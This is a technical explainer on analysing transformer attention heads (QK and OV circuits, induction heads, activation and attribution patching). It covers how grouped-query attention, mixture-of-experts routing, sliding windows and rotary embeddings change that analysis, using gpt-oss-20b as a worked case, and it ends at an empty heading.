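# Analysing attention heads in models with grouped-query attention, mixture-of-experts layers and sliding windows

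## How attention heads are analysed, and what current models change

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer language model that move information from one position in a text to another. Nearly all current large language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. It does this in a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, each with its own heads, so even a modest model has hundreds of heads. In circuit analysis, researchers try to find which heads produce a given behaviour, what each of them does, and how one head's result reaches another. Circuit analysis is a branch of mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to turn trained networks back into algorithms that people can follow.

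Researchers developed the method on GPT-2 and small models of similar design. Most open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) have since changed that design in one or more ways: several heads share one set of keys and values, a layer holds many feed-forward networks of which each token uses only a few, or some heads attend only to the most recent stretch of text. Much of the mathematics still applies, but it is hard to tell which parts do without first working through the original version.

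### The residual stream and the parts of a layer

The model turns each token into an embedding, a vector of $d_{\text{model}}$ numbers. It also keeps a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream equals the embedding plus the sum of all earlier outputs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the only way for later components to access earlier results. A component "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "writes" to it by adding a vector. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the stream into logits.

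A layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Each attention head has four matrices. The query matrix $W_Q$, key matrix $W_K$ and value matrix $W_V$ each have size $d_{\text{head}} \times d_{\text{model}}$ and compress the stream into a short vector. The output matrix $W_O$, of size $d_{\text{model}} \times d_{\text{head}}$, expands a short vector back to full width. The toy models in Elhage and colleagues' paper typically have 12 heads of dimension 64 and a stream of width 768.

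The feed-forward part (often called the MLP) works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by an input matrix, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream. Elhage and colleagues left feed-forward layers out of their toy models because they had made little progress in understanding them. They acknowledged that these layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

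Textbooks usually describe attention as concatenating the results of all heads into one long vector and multiplying it by one large output matrix. Splitting that matrix into one block per head turns the product into a sum of separate head outputs, which justifies analysing heads individually. Each head works independently of the others in its layer and adds its own vector to the residual stream.

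### The QK and OV circuits

Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. A head computes queries, keys and values,

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j,$$

and scores each earlier position $j$ by the dot product of $q_i$ and $k_j$, divided by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$. The softmax function turns the scores for position $i$ into attention weights $A_{ij}$, which are positive and sum to one. The head then averages the values with these weights and multiplies the average by $W_O$. Substituting the definitions gives

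$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j .$$

The queries, keys and values no longer appear separately, leaving two products, $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, both of size $d_{\text{model}} \times d_{\text{model}}$. The QK circuit determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit determines what it copies from there and writes. Each product has rank at most $d_{\text{head}}$, so each head in the 768-wide toy models reads from and writes to subspaces of at most 64 dimensions.

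One consequence is that a key vector has no meaning by itself, because multiplying $W_K$ by any invertible matrix $M$ and $W_Q$ by the inverse transpose of $M$ leaves the scores unchanged. Another is that the two circuits can be analysed separately. If a researcher records the attention weights on one run and holds them fixed on the next, the head's output becomes a linear function of the residual stream, which many later tools rely on.

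An attention map, the most familiar picture of a head, shows only $A$. The reference note *Query-Key and Output-Value Circuits* points out that a head can attend to the right token but write something irrelevant, or attend to a token that looks unimportant and write the feature that matters.

For heads in the first layer, analysts can express both circuits in terms of tokens by multiplying in the embedding matrix $W_E$ and the unembedding matrix $W_U$. $W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E$ then lists how strongly every token attends to every other token, and $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ lists how attending to one token changes the logit of another. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained models small enough for a person to read these tables in full. The vocabulary had eight tokens, and the task was a simplified version of a standard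 test. In the standard test, the model is given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and must supply "Mary", the name that occurs only once. A model with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about one half, because its QK table was nearly flat, so the head attended to both names alike, and its OV table promoted whichever name the head attended to. A model with two heads in the same layer solved the task perfectly. One head's output lay closest to the sum of the two name directions and the other's lay closest to their difference, so the wrong name roughly cancelled when the outputs were added in the residual stream.

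With a real vocabulary, the table might be 50,000 by 50,000 tokens, which is too large to read by eye. Elhage and colleagues therefore keep the matrices in factored form and summarise them by their eigenvalues, which they can compute from a 64-by-64 matrix. Mostly positive eigenvalues in the OV table suggest that a head copies, meaning that attending to a token raises that token's own logit. Elhage and colleagues regard this as good evidence of copying, but not as a definition of it.

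The formulas also leave out normalisation and position. Models normalise the residual stream before each layer reads it, which multiplies each vector by a number that depends on the text. Elhage and colleagues fold the rest of the normalisation into the weights and accept the varying scale, which makes paths through different layers harder to compare. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026), a study of a different family of language models, avoids this problem by converting trained models into ones without the normalisation. Most current models also use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that grows with position. The score then contains $W_Q^\top R_{j-i} W_K$, where the rotation $R_{j-i}$ depends on the distance between the two tokens, so the head has in effect one QK matrix for each distance.

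### Composition and the induction circuit

Every head reads a stream that contains the outputs of earlier layers, so a head in a later layer (head 2) can build on the output of a head in an earlier layer (head 1). Interpretability researchers call this composition. It has three forms, depending on which of head 2's matrices reads head 1's output.

| Form | What the later head reads from the earlier one | Product of matrices | Effect |
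|---|---|---|---|
| Query composition | the content of its queries | $(W_{QK}^{2})^{\top} W_{OV}^{1}$ | changes what the later head looks for |
| Key composition | the content of its keys | $W_{QK}^{2}\, W_{OV}^{1}$ | changes which positions match |
| Value composition | the content of its values | $W_{OV}^{2}\, W_{OV}^{1}$ | changes what the later head moves |

Two heads chained by value composition behave like one extra head, with attention pattern $A^2A^1$ and output matrix $W_{OV}^2W_{OV}^1$. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. Query and key composition have no equally simple form, because they act inside the softmax.

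The standard example is the induction circuit, which Elhage and colleagues found in two-layer attention-only models. Suppose a text contains "Ada Lovelace", each word a single token, and "Ada" appears again later. The circuit predicts "Lovelace" as follows.

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at the position of "Lovelace" attends one step back and writes a trace of "Ada" into the stream there.
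2. In the second layer, at the new "Ada", the induction head forms a query from the current token. The key at "Lovelace" now carries the trace of "Ada", so query and key match, and the head attends to "Lovelace".
3. The induction head's OV circuit copies: it raises the logit of the token it attends to.

Step 2 is key composition. The score between positions $i$ and $j$ contains the term $x_i^\top W_{QK}^{2} W_{OV}^{1} x_{j-1}$, which compares the current token with the token *before* position $j$. A single layer cannot do this, because without the previous-token head the key at "Lovelace" depends on "Lovelace" alone. The induction head's attention pattern would also mislead anyone who took it as the whole explanation, because it does not show that the head depends on the previous-token head.

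Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined induction heads by their behaviour, which can be tested without analysing weights. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying). They followed 34 transformers through training and ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. In small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all of the improvement in prediction that comes from having more context. They acknowledged that their evidence for large models was only correlational. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the induction head as the prototypical circuit.

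Models can produce the same behaviour through different connections between heads. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a version that uses query composition: an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and a later head shifts that position forward by one. This works only if the residual stream carries explicit position information, which rotary embeddings do not add. *Talking Heads* (2024) describes two couplings in GPT-2's circuit for the John-and-Mary task. One links a head that detects duplicate names to an "inhibition" head through values. The other links inhibition heads, through queries, to the "mover" heads that copy a name into the output, and makes the mover heads avoid the repeated name.

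Analysts can use the weights alone to estimate how strongly two heads compose. Elhage and colleagues divide the overall size (the Frobenius norm) of the product in the table by the sizes of its two factors. A bug in their software distorted the original diagram, and the corrected one showed more composition than they had first reported, with two of the induction heads also drawing on a head that attends to the last several tokens. A high score means only that one head could read another's output. Analysts need an experiment to find out whether it does so on a given text and whether the model's answer depends on it.

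### Experiments on a running model

In ablation, researchers replace a component's output with zero or an average and measure how much worse the model performs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, find the average slightly more principled, since an activation of zero has no special meaning. *Induction in Both Directions* replaces each head's output with its mean over prompts that contain no repetition, then measures how much the model's ability to continue repeated text drops. Ablation can understate a head's importance. When researchers ablate one of GPT-2's mover heads, previously inactive backup heads take over its function, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which such compensation restored about 70% of the lost effect.

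Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another input and measures the change in output. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with an example. The model first processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the experimenter saves the activations. It then processes "The Colosseum is in", which gives the normal answer, "Rome". Finally, it processes the Colosseum prompt again with one activation replaced by its saved value. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried the difference between the landmarks. Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, the test doesn't pick out components that handle things like English grammar, which ablation would also affect.

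The direction of the swap determines what it tests. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, patching clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. If an output needs both components A and B, restoring A alone does nothing, but corrupting A alone breaks the output. If either component is enough, restoring A alone restores the output, but corrupting A alone does nothing. Path patching refines the method by letting the swapped activation reach only one chosen later component, which separates a direct effect from one that passes through other heads.

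Patching needs a separate run for every component, and that becomes expensive in large models. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients. If $a$ is the activation, $\delta$ the change that the patch would make and $M$ the measured output, the true effect and its estimate are

$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a), \qquad \hat\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta .$$

The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with the patch, but it often doesn't. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found the method useful for locating circuits, although its estimates correlated only weakly with real patching ($R^2 = 0.27$). Attention is one cause of the error. When a head attends almost entirely to one position, small changes in the scores barely change the weights, so the gradient is close to zero even if a full patch would redirect the head. Elhage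 and colleagues had anticipated this problem for induction heads, and *AtP* (2024) confirmed that it produces false negatives and recomputed the softmax exactly to avoid them.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to nonlinearities later in the network rather than to the patched component itself. They correct it with a second-order term, $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$. On Llama-3.1-8B, applying the correction in five steps reduced the error by up to 82%. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) proposes a correction that needs less compute, which is to patch only a few components exactly. This can remove much of the error, since four components accounted for 80% of it on GPT-2.

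Direct logit attribution requires no intervention. It projects a component's output onto the output vocabulary to see which tokens the component favours. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) defines it for heads, feed-forward blocks and single neurons alike. For a head at the final position $T$ and a candidate token $y$ with unembedding vector $u_y$, the contribution is

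$$u_y^\top h(x)_T = \sum_{j \le T} A_{Tj}\; u_y^\top W_{OV}\, x_j ,$$

so it splits further by source position. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses this split to measure how much two different spans of a prompt each push the next token through each head. The weakness is in the word "direct". A head whose output matters only because later heads read it gets no credit, and late layers, which sit next to the output, get too much. In one model that *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) examined, the later half of the layers received about twice the direct credit of the earlier half. Removing the 16 top components changed 32% of predictions for the later half and 29% for the earlier, which is hardly a difference.

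### Three conditions behind the method

These methods were developed on models that meet three conditions. Each head has its own key and value matrices, every token passes through the same feed-forward function in a given layer, and every head can attend to any earlier position. Elhage and colleagues chose such "dense" attention for their toy models for simplicity. GPT-2 meets all three conditions, but GPT-3 already restricted attention in every other layer to a band of recent tokens.

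Grouped-query attention breaks the condition on keys and values because several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. Sharing saves memory, since a model must store the keys and values of all earlier tokens while it generates text. From here on, "head" means a query head, which has one attention pattern and its own query and output matrices. The shared pair of key and value matrices is a key-value head, and the query heads that use it form a group. Each query head still has its own QK and OV circuits, but the QK circuits in a group share a key matrix and the OV circuits share a value matrix. Changing a key or a value therefore changes it for the whole group.

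Expert routing breaks the condition on the feed-forward layer. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small linear map, the router, that scores them for each token and selects the top few. The router reads the residual stream, which the heads write to, so ablating or patching a head can send a token to different experts downstream. The measured effect then includes both the head's own contribution and the effects of the switch. Gradients don't reflect such a switch until it happens. Zhang and Wang's error analysis assumes that the output varies smoothly along the path of the patch, which is false wherever the hard selection of experts changes.

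Sliding windows break the condition on reach. A head in a local layer can attend only to the last $w$ tokens, called the window, while a head in a global layer can attend to all earlier ones. An induction head in a local layer therefore cannot attend to "Lovelace" if the name last appeared before the window, however highly its QK circuit would score it, but a previous-token head is unaffected. The purpose is again to save memory. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) states that, in a 2-billion-parameter model with a context of 32,000 tokens, stored keys and values added 60% to memory use when all layers were global, and less than 15% in a design with 1,024-token windows.

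### The configuration of gpt-oss-20b

OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b has all three features and a fully published layout, which makes it a convenient case for arithmetic. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives these figures:

| Property | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|
| Layers | 24 |
| Width of the residual stream | 2,880 |
| Query heads per layer | 64, each of dimension 64 |
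| Key-value heads per layer | 8 |
| Experts per layer | 32, of which the router selects 4 for each token |
| Attention span | layers alternate between a 128-token window and full attention |
| Longest context | 131,072 tokens |
| Vocabulary | 201,088 tokens |
| Parameters | 20.9 billion, of which 3.6 billion are active for each token |

The model thus has 1,536 query heads and 192 key-value heads, with eight query heads to a group, and 12 local and 12 global layers. The query, key, value and output matrices have about 0.64 billion parameters, in line with the total on the model card. They would have about 1.13 billion if every query head had separate keys and values. The experts contain most of the remaining parameters. Choosing 4 of the 32 experts in a layer allows 35,960 possible selections, and the model weights the four outputs by a softmax over their router scores.

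Two details matter when interpreting individual heads. First, the 64 heads in a layer have a combined width of 4,096, more than the residual stream's 2,880 dimensions, so they cannot all write to separate subspaces. In Elhage and colleagues' toy models, the two widths were equal. Second, each head has a learned term in the denominator of its softmax, which lets its attention weights sum to less than one. In older designs the weights must sum to one, so unneeded attention has to go to some position, called an attention sink. For example, when an induction head in the toy models found no match, it attended to the first token and did nothing.

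Two other models help to separate the features:

| Model | Keys and values | Feed-forward layer | Attention span |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | shared within groups | 4 of 32 experts | 128-token window in every other layer |
| Gemma 3 27B | shared within groups | one network for all tokens | five local layers (1,024 tokens) for each global layer |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | shared within groups | mixture of experts | all 48 layers global |

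The Gemma row is based on Google DeepMind's report, and the Qwen row on the *LLM Architecture Gallery*, an online catalogue of model designs. An effect that appears in gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B-A3B but not in Gemma 3 is probably related to routing. However, the models also differ in training data and many other ways, so such comparisons are only suggestive.

Shared keys and values are the most widespread of the changes. LLM Architecture Gallery's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* counts 96 models out of 138 that use grouped-query attention or a close relative, and *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* also finds that it has largely replaced separate keys and values for each head. Larger models still use the full combination. One card in the gallery lists 36 sliding-window layers and 12 global ones, grouped-query attention, and 8 of 384 experts for each token, plus two that every token uses.

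The developers of closed frontier models do not publish these details. In a table ranking Gemma 3 against its competitors, Google DeepMind's report lists architecture and parameter count for the open models but has dashes for GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's own Gemini 2.0 models. Even with those details, outside researchers could not analyse the closed models' heads, because forming a QK or OV product requires the weights and patching requires access to the activations. The evidence on how sharing, routing and windows affect heads therefore comes from open-weight models, and outsiders can only guess whether it applies to closed ones.

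## What shared keys and values do to the QK and OV matrices

In the formulas for a head's two circuits under grouped-query attention, the superscript $h$ marks what belongs to the query head alone and $g$ marks the matrices that it shares with its group:

$$W_{QK}^{h} = (W_Q^{h})^\top W_K^{g}, \qquad W_{OV}^{h} = W_O^{h}\, W_V^{g}.$$

Sharing keys and values does not change the size or maximum rank of a head's QK and OV matrices, so a single head looks no different from a head in GPT-2. The difference appears when analysts compare heads, because the 64 QK matrices and 64 OV matrices in a layer of gpt-oss-20b are built from only 8 key matrices and 8 value matrices.

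Software can make the sharing easy to miss. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.components.grouped_query_attention*, a documentation page for a widely used interpretability library, describes code that stores shared weights once per key-value head and repeats them for each query head on request. For a model with gpt-oss-20b's dimensions, a user who requests a layer's value matrices gets 64, made up of eight distinct matrices each repeated eight times in a row.

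### What a group can read and write

Adding up the heads of a group gives the group's total output at position $i$:

$$o_i^{g} = \sum_{j \le i} \Big( \sum_{h \in g} A_{ij}^{h}\, W_O^{h} \Big) W_V^{g}\, x_j .$$

Everything the group takes from a source token $x_j$ passes through $W_V^g$. This matrix has $d_{\text{head}}$ rows, so it can read a subspace of at most $d_{\text{head}}$ dimensions from the residual stream. In gpt-oss-20b, the eight heads in a group all read the same 64-dimensional subspace of the 2,880-dimensional residual stream. With separate value matrices, they could read up to 512 dimensions.

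The limit also applies to the layer as a whole. Eight value matrices cover at most 512 dimensions, so at least 2,368 dimensions of a source token have no effect on what the layer's heads copy. The same bound holds for keys, although they may use a different 512 dimensions. If each of the 64 heads had its own key and value matrices, together they could cover the whole stream. The information that one layer doesn't read stays in the stream, and other layers may read it because their key and value matrices are different.

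Each head writes to its own subspace, spanned by the columns of its $W_O^h$, so a group in gpt-oss-20b can read 64 dimensions but write to as many as 512. The heads can also attend to different positions even though they share keys, because each head's query weights the key dimensions differently.

If two heads in a group have identical attention patterns, the inner sum reduces to $A_{ij}(W_O^1 + W_O^2)$, and the pair acts as one head whose output matrix is the sum of theirs. Two ordinary heads with identical patterns also combine into one linear map, $W_O^1W_V^1 + W_O^2W_V^2$, but its rank can reach $2d_{\text{head}}$, twice the maximum for a single head of that size. Within a group the rank is at most $d_{\text{head}}$, so the first head alone could produce the same result with a different output matrix.

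The way two such heads divide their combined output is also arbitrary. Adding any matrix $D$ to $W_O^1$ and subtracting it from $W_O^2$ leaves the model's output unchanged, but it can change each head's direct logit attribution. Trained heads probably never have exactly equal patterns on all texts, but when their patterns are nearly equal on the texts under study, the sum of their contributions is more informative than either one.

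### An example with one-dimensional heads

Suppose the residual stream has three coordinates and two heads with $d_{\text{head}} = 1$ form a group. They share the value matrix $W_V = (1\;\,0\;\,0)$, which reads the first coordinate. Head 1 writes to the second coordinate through its output matrix $W_O^1 = (0, 1, 0)^\top$, and head 2 writes to the third through $W_O^2 = (0, 0, 1)^\top$. Two earlier tokens, a and b, have first coordinates 2 and 10, so their values are 2 and 10.

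| | Attention to a (value 2) | Attention to b (value 10) | Weighted average | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 4 | (0, 4, 0) |
| Head 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 8 | (0, 0, 8) |

The group adds (0, 4, 8) to the stream. The values have only one dimension, but the group's output can vary in two, because the heads average the same values with different weights. Changing the second or third coordinate of token a or b would not change either head's values and could affect the output only through the keys.

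If head 2 has the same attention weights as head 1, the total becomes (0, 4, 4), which is what a single head with output matrix $(0, 1, 1)^\top$ would write. If head 2 had its own value matrix and read the third coordinate, no single one-dimensional head could replace the pair, even with identical attention.

### Changing the basis once per group

In the same example, the value and output weights can be rescaled without changing what the group writes, but both heads must use the same factor. If $W_V$ is multiplied by 5, the values become 10 and 50, and dividing both output matrices by 5 keeps the group's output at (0, 4, 8). Dividing only head 1's output matrix would make head 2 write 40 instead of 8. With separate value matrices, each head could have its own factor, such as 5 for one and −2 for the other.

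For larger heads, an invertible matrix takes the place of the factor. An ordinary head has one such matrix for its keys and queries and another for its values and outputs, both independent of every other head. Under sharing, each group has one pair, $N_g$ and $M_g$, and the change must include every head $h$ in the group:

$$W_K^{g} \to N_g W_K^{g}, \quad W_Q^{h} \to N_g^{-\top} W_Q^{h}; \qquad W_V^{g} \to M_g W_V^{g}, \quad W_O^{h} \to W_O^{h} M_g^{-1}.$$

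The matrices cancel in both products, so no QK or OV matrix changes. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (Morrow, 2026) counts the resulting redundant parameters. A layer of Llama-2-70B has 64 query heads of dimension 128 in 8 groups. With separate keys, its query-key side would have $64 \times 128^2 = 1{,}048{,}576$ redundant parameters, and sharing alone reduces this to $8 \times 128^2 = 131{,}072$. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) proves that these group-wise changes account for all equivalent settings of the weights, provided the matrices have full rank and no two heads have the same attention matrix. The second condition excludes the case above, in which $D$ can move freely between two output matrices.

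Value vectors are directly comparable within a group because its heads share them. Coordinate 17 of a value vector is the same quantity for all eight heads, and column 17 of each head's output matrix is what that head writes per unit of it. Subtracting one head's output matrix from another's therefore gives a meaningful difference. Coordinate 17 in another group is an unrelated quantity. Changing one group's basis while keeping the other's fixed can give their value vectors almost any cosine similarity without altering the model. To compare value vectors across groups, an analyst has to multiply them by the output matrices first to put both in the residual stream.

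Angles and lengths are unreliable even within a group. The value vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but the invertible matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) turns them into (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. If the output matrices compensate, the model computes exactly what it did before. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) proves for queries and keys that any similarity formula that is linear in each vector and unaffected by every change of basis must always give zero. Doubling both vectors is a change of basis, so it must leave the result unchanged, but linearity multiplies the result by four. A change of basis does preserve whether two vectors are equal, whether one is a multiple of the other, and more generally whether some vectors are linear combinations of the rest.

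A published model has one fixed set of weights, so its angles are definite numbers, but they depend partly on accidents of training and processing. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) tested how much such accidents can affect measures based on gradients by multiplying a head's query matrix by a constant and dividing its key matrix by the same constant. This leaves all predictions unchanged but rescales the gradients. Across 66 tests on text classifiers, typically only one of the three heads with the largest gradients before the change was still in the top three afterwards. In one sentiment classifier, removing the 22 lowest-ranked heads left an accuracy of 94.84% under one scaling and 50.92% under the other, although the two lists differed in only four heads.

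Kim notes that under grouped-query attention this scaling ambiguity applies to whole groups. A uniform rescaling multiplies the query gradients of all heads in a group by the same factor, so the ranking of heads by query gradient stays the same within a group but can change across groups.

The same problem arises when comparing models. *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* (2025) aligns two grouped-query models before combining their weights. For each group, it fits one rotation to the key matrix and all the query matrices together, then another to the value matrix and all the output matrices. Fitting a separate rotation to each query head would be wrong because the heads in a group share one key matrix.

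### Weight-based measures under sharing

Several methods look for related heads using only the weights. When heads share keys and values, such a method still works only if its measure of similarity does not depend on the arbitrary basis and does not reflect similarity that the architecture guarantees.

Composition scores pass on the first count. Elhage and colleagues compute them from complete QK and OV products, in which $N_g$ and $M_g$ cancel. On the second count they are only partly safe. For key composition between an earlier head 1 and a later head $h$, the product is

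$$W_{QK}^{h}\, W_{OV}^{1} = (W_Q^{h})^\top \big( W_K^{g}\, W_O^{1} \big) W_V^{1}.$$

The factor in brackets is the same for every $h$ in the later group. If it is zero, head 1 has no key composition with any head in that group, and if it is large, all of their scores tend to rise together. Value composition likewise contains the common factor $W_V^g W_O^1$. Query composition has no such shared factor, because each head reads head 1's output through its own query matrix. Eight high key-composition scores in one group may therefore all reflect the same shared factor, while eight high query-composition scores reflect eight separate query matrices.

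Singular value decomposition splits an OV matrix into at most $d_{\text{head}}$ components, each of which reads from one direction, scales the result by its singular value and writes to one direction. *Talking Heads* used it because ordinary composition scores in GPT-2 were too noisy to identify heads that were known to interact. Scores for single components were much clearer, and one component of an inhibition head had a composition score with a mover head five standard deviations above the average for that head's components. Deleting the highest-scoring component usually reduced the mover head's preference for the correct name by 7–14%. The method found such narrow channels for query and value composition, but not for key composition.

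GPT-2 has separate keys and values for each head, so results from it need a different baseline in a grouped model. The decomposition of a complete OV product doesn't depend on the basis, but the reading directions of all heads in a group lie in the same subspace. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions have an average squared cosine of $1/d$. In gpt-oss-20b, the shared subspace has 64 dimensions, so this average is 1/64 for two heads in the same group, compared with 1/2,880 for directions drawn from the whole residual stream. A cosine of 0.12 is therefore expected by chance within a group, although it would be remarkable between groups. Sharing doesn't constrain the writing directions. In QK matrices, it constrains the directions on the key side but not those on the query side.

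Decomposing $W_V^g$ by itself is a mistake for a different reason. A change of basis for the value vectors preserves the subspace that this matrix reads, but changes its singular values and the individual directions within that subspace. Only the product of $W_V^g$ with an output matrix has components that don't depend on the choice of basis.

The projection kernel compares subspaces and ignores the size of the weights. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, take, for example, the subspace that an earlier head writes to and the subspace that a later head's query matrix reads from. If $U$ and $U'$ are matrices whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces, each of dimension $m$, the kernel is

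$$\mathrm{PK} = \lVert U^\top U' \rVert_F^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \cos^2\theta_k ,$$

where the $\theta_k$ are the angles between the subspaces. It runs from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to $m$ for identical ones, and it averages $m^2/d_{\text{model}}$ for random ones, about 1.4 in gpt-oss-20b. No change of basis inside a head affects it, because the subspaces stay the same.

On GPT-2, the projection kernel worked better than the composition score. Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked pairs of heads by each measure and checked whether the top pairs involved the 36 heads to which they had assigned roles such as induction or name moving. They scored the rankings by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. The projection kernel averaged 0.395 and the composition score averaged 0.265.

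They then applied it to Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, in which 14 query heads per layer share two key-value heads, and repeated the shared weights for each query head. One test ranked all 56,280 pairs of heads by the similarity of their matrices to see whether pairs with the same role came first. For induction heads, the projection kernel scored 0.145 on both key and value matrices, but only 0.030 on query matrices and 0.025 on output matrices. The higher scores don't show on their own that induction heads have characteristic key and value subspaces, because query heads that share a key-value head have identical key and value matrices.

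Sharing alone produces almost exactly these numbers. If consecutive heads form the groups, each group has seven heads and 21 pairs, so the 48 groups contain 1,008 pairs with identical key matrices, all tied at the maximum score. These include 10 of the 36 pairs of induction heads. The first point on the precision-recall curve then has a recall of 10/36 and a precision of 10/1,008, and the area under a straight line to it from perfect precision at zero recall is 0.14. The same calculation gives 0.05 for heads that detect duplicate tokens and 0.07 for name movers, which also match the reported key and value scores. No two previous-token heads are in the same group, and the projection kernel scored 0.001 for them on both matrices.

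The key and value results are therefore not evidence that heads with the same role resemble each other. Yamagiwa and colleagues mention the ties when discussing another analysis, which excluded Qwen2, and warn that the method may not carry over directly to grouped-query models. Comparisons that involve only query and output matrices avoid the problem. Averaged over all roles, the projection kernel scored 0.027 on queries and 0.006 on outputs, against 0.007 and 0.003 for composition scores. It also did better at detecting the annotated heads from the overlap between outputs and queries (0.247 against 0.140). The projection kernel therefore still seems somewhat useful in a grouped model, although all of these scores are low. Comparing an earlier head's output with a later head's keys or values gives the same score for every head in the later head's group, so the comparison can identify the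 group but not the individual head.

For two heads in the same group, sharing has the following effects:

| Comparison | Does sharing force a similarity? |
|---|---|
| Subspace that the keys read | yes, identical |
| Subspace that the values read | yes, identical |
| Key or value composition with the same earlier head | partly, through a common factor |
| Individual reading directions of the OV matrices | partly, since they lie in one small subspace |
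| Query matrices and query composition | no |
| Output matrices and the subspaces they write to | no |
| Attention patterns | no, although all heads match against the same keys |

Evidence that two heads in a group do the same job has to come from the lower rows, or from experiments such as ablation. Similar query matrices are better evidence within a group than they would be elsewhere, because the heads share a basis and

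$$W_{QK}^{1} - W_{QK}^{2} = (W_Q^{1} - W_Q^{2})^\top W_K^{g}.$$

Two heads in the same group share a key matrix, so if their query matrices are also equal, their attention scores are equal on every text. This doesn't follow for heads in different groups, because their key matrices can differ.

### Rotary position encoding

With rotary position encoding, each head has a family of QK matrices, $(W_Q^{h})^\top R_{j-i}\, W_K^{g}$, one for each distance between two tokens. The rotation $R_{j-i}$ splits the $d_{\text{head}}$ coordinates into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the distance. Suppose a head has a single pair that rotates by 30 degrees per token, and the query and key are both (1, 0) before rotation. Their dot product is 1 at distance zero, 0 at three tokens and −1 at six, so the same content can raise the attention score at one distance and lower it at another.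 Real heads have many pairs that rotate at different speeds, and the slowest rotate very little even across a long stretch of text.

An analyst who multiplies $W_Q^h$ and $W_K^g$ and leaves out the rotation gets the matrix for a token attending to itself. That matrix may be a poor guide to an induction head that has to match tokens hundreds of positions apart, unless the match relies on slowly rotating pairs of dimensions. Composition scores that involve queries or keys have the same weakness, as do methods that divide an attention score among interpretable features. The subspace results still hold because rotation happens after the key matrix has read the source token. The QK matrix for every relative position and every head in the group therefore reads the same $d_{\text{head}}$ dimensions of the source token.

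Rotary encoding also removes most of the freedom to change the basis of queries and keys. $N_g$ must now cancel at every distance between tokens, so it must commute with all the rotations. Morrow shows that this leaves one rotation and one scale factor for each pair of coordinates, or $d_{\text{head}}$ free parameters instead of $d_{\text{head}}^2$. In the Llama-2-70B example, the redundant query-key parameters in a layer fall from 131,072 to 1,024. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) derives the same restriction and confirms that the basis of values and outputs can still be changed freely, since no rotation comes between them.

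*GaugeQuant* (2026), which rotates weights to make models easier to compress, uses one free rotation per key-value head on the value side. It does not rotate the query-key side, because rotations within pairs of dimensions leave too few parameters to be useful. *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* fits an unrestricted query-key rotation to each group, which would generally change the attention scores of a model with rotary encoding.

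A smaller freedom makes interpretation easier because fewer properties of the weights are arbitrary. Within each pair of coordinates, a permitted change rotates the query and key by the same angle and scales them by reciprocal factors. Each pair's contribution to the attention score is therefore well defined, so an analyst can examine which rotation speeds a head relies on. The cosine similarity between two whole key vectors is still arbitrary, because each pair can have its own scale factor. Yao and colleagues reach the same conclusion for rotary models.

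### QK normalisation

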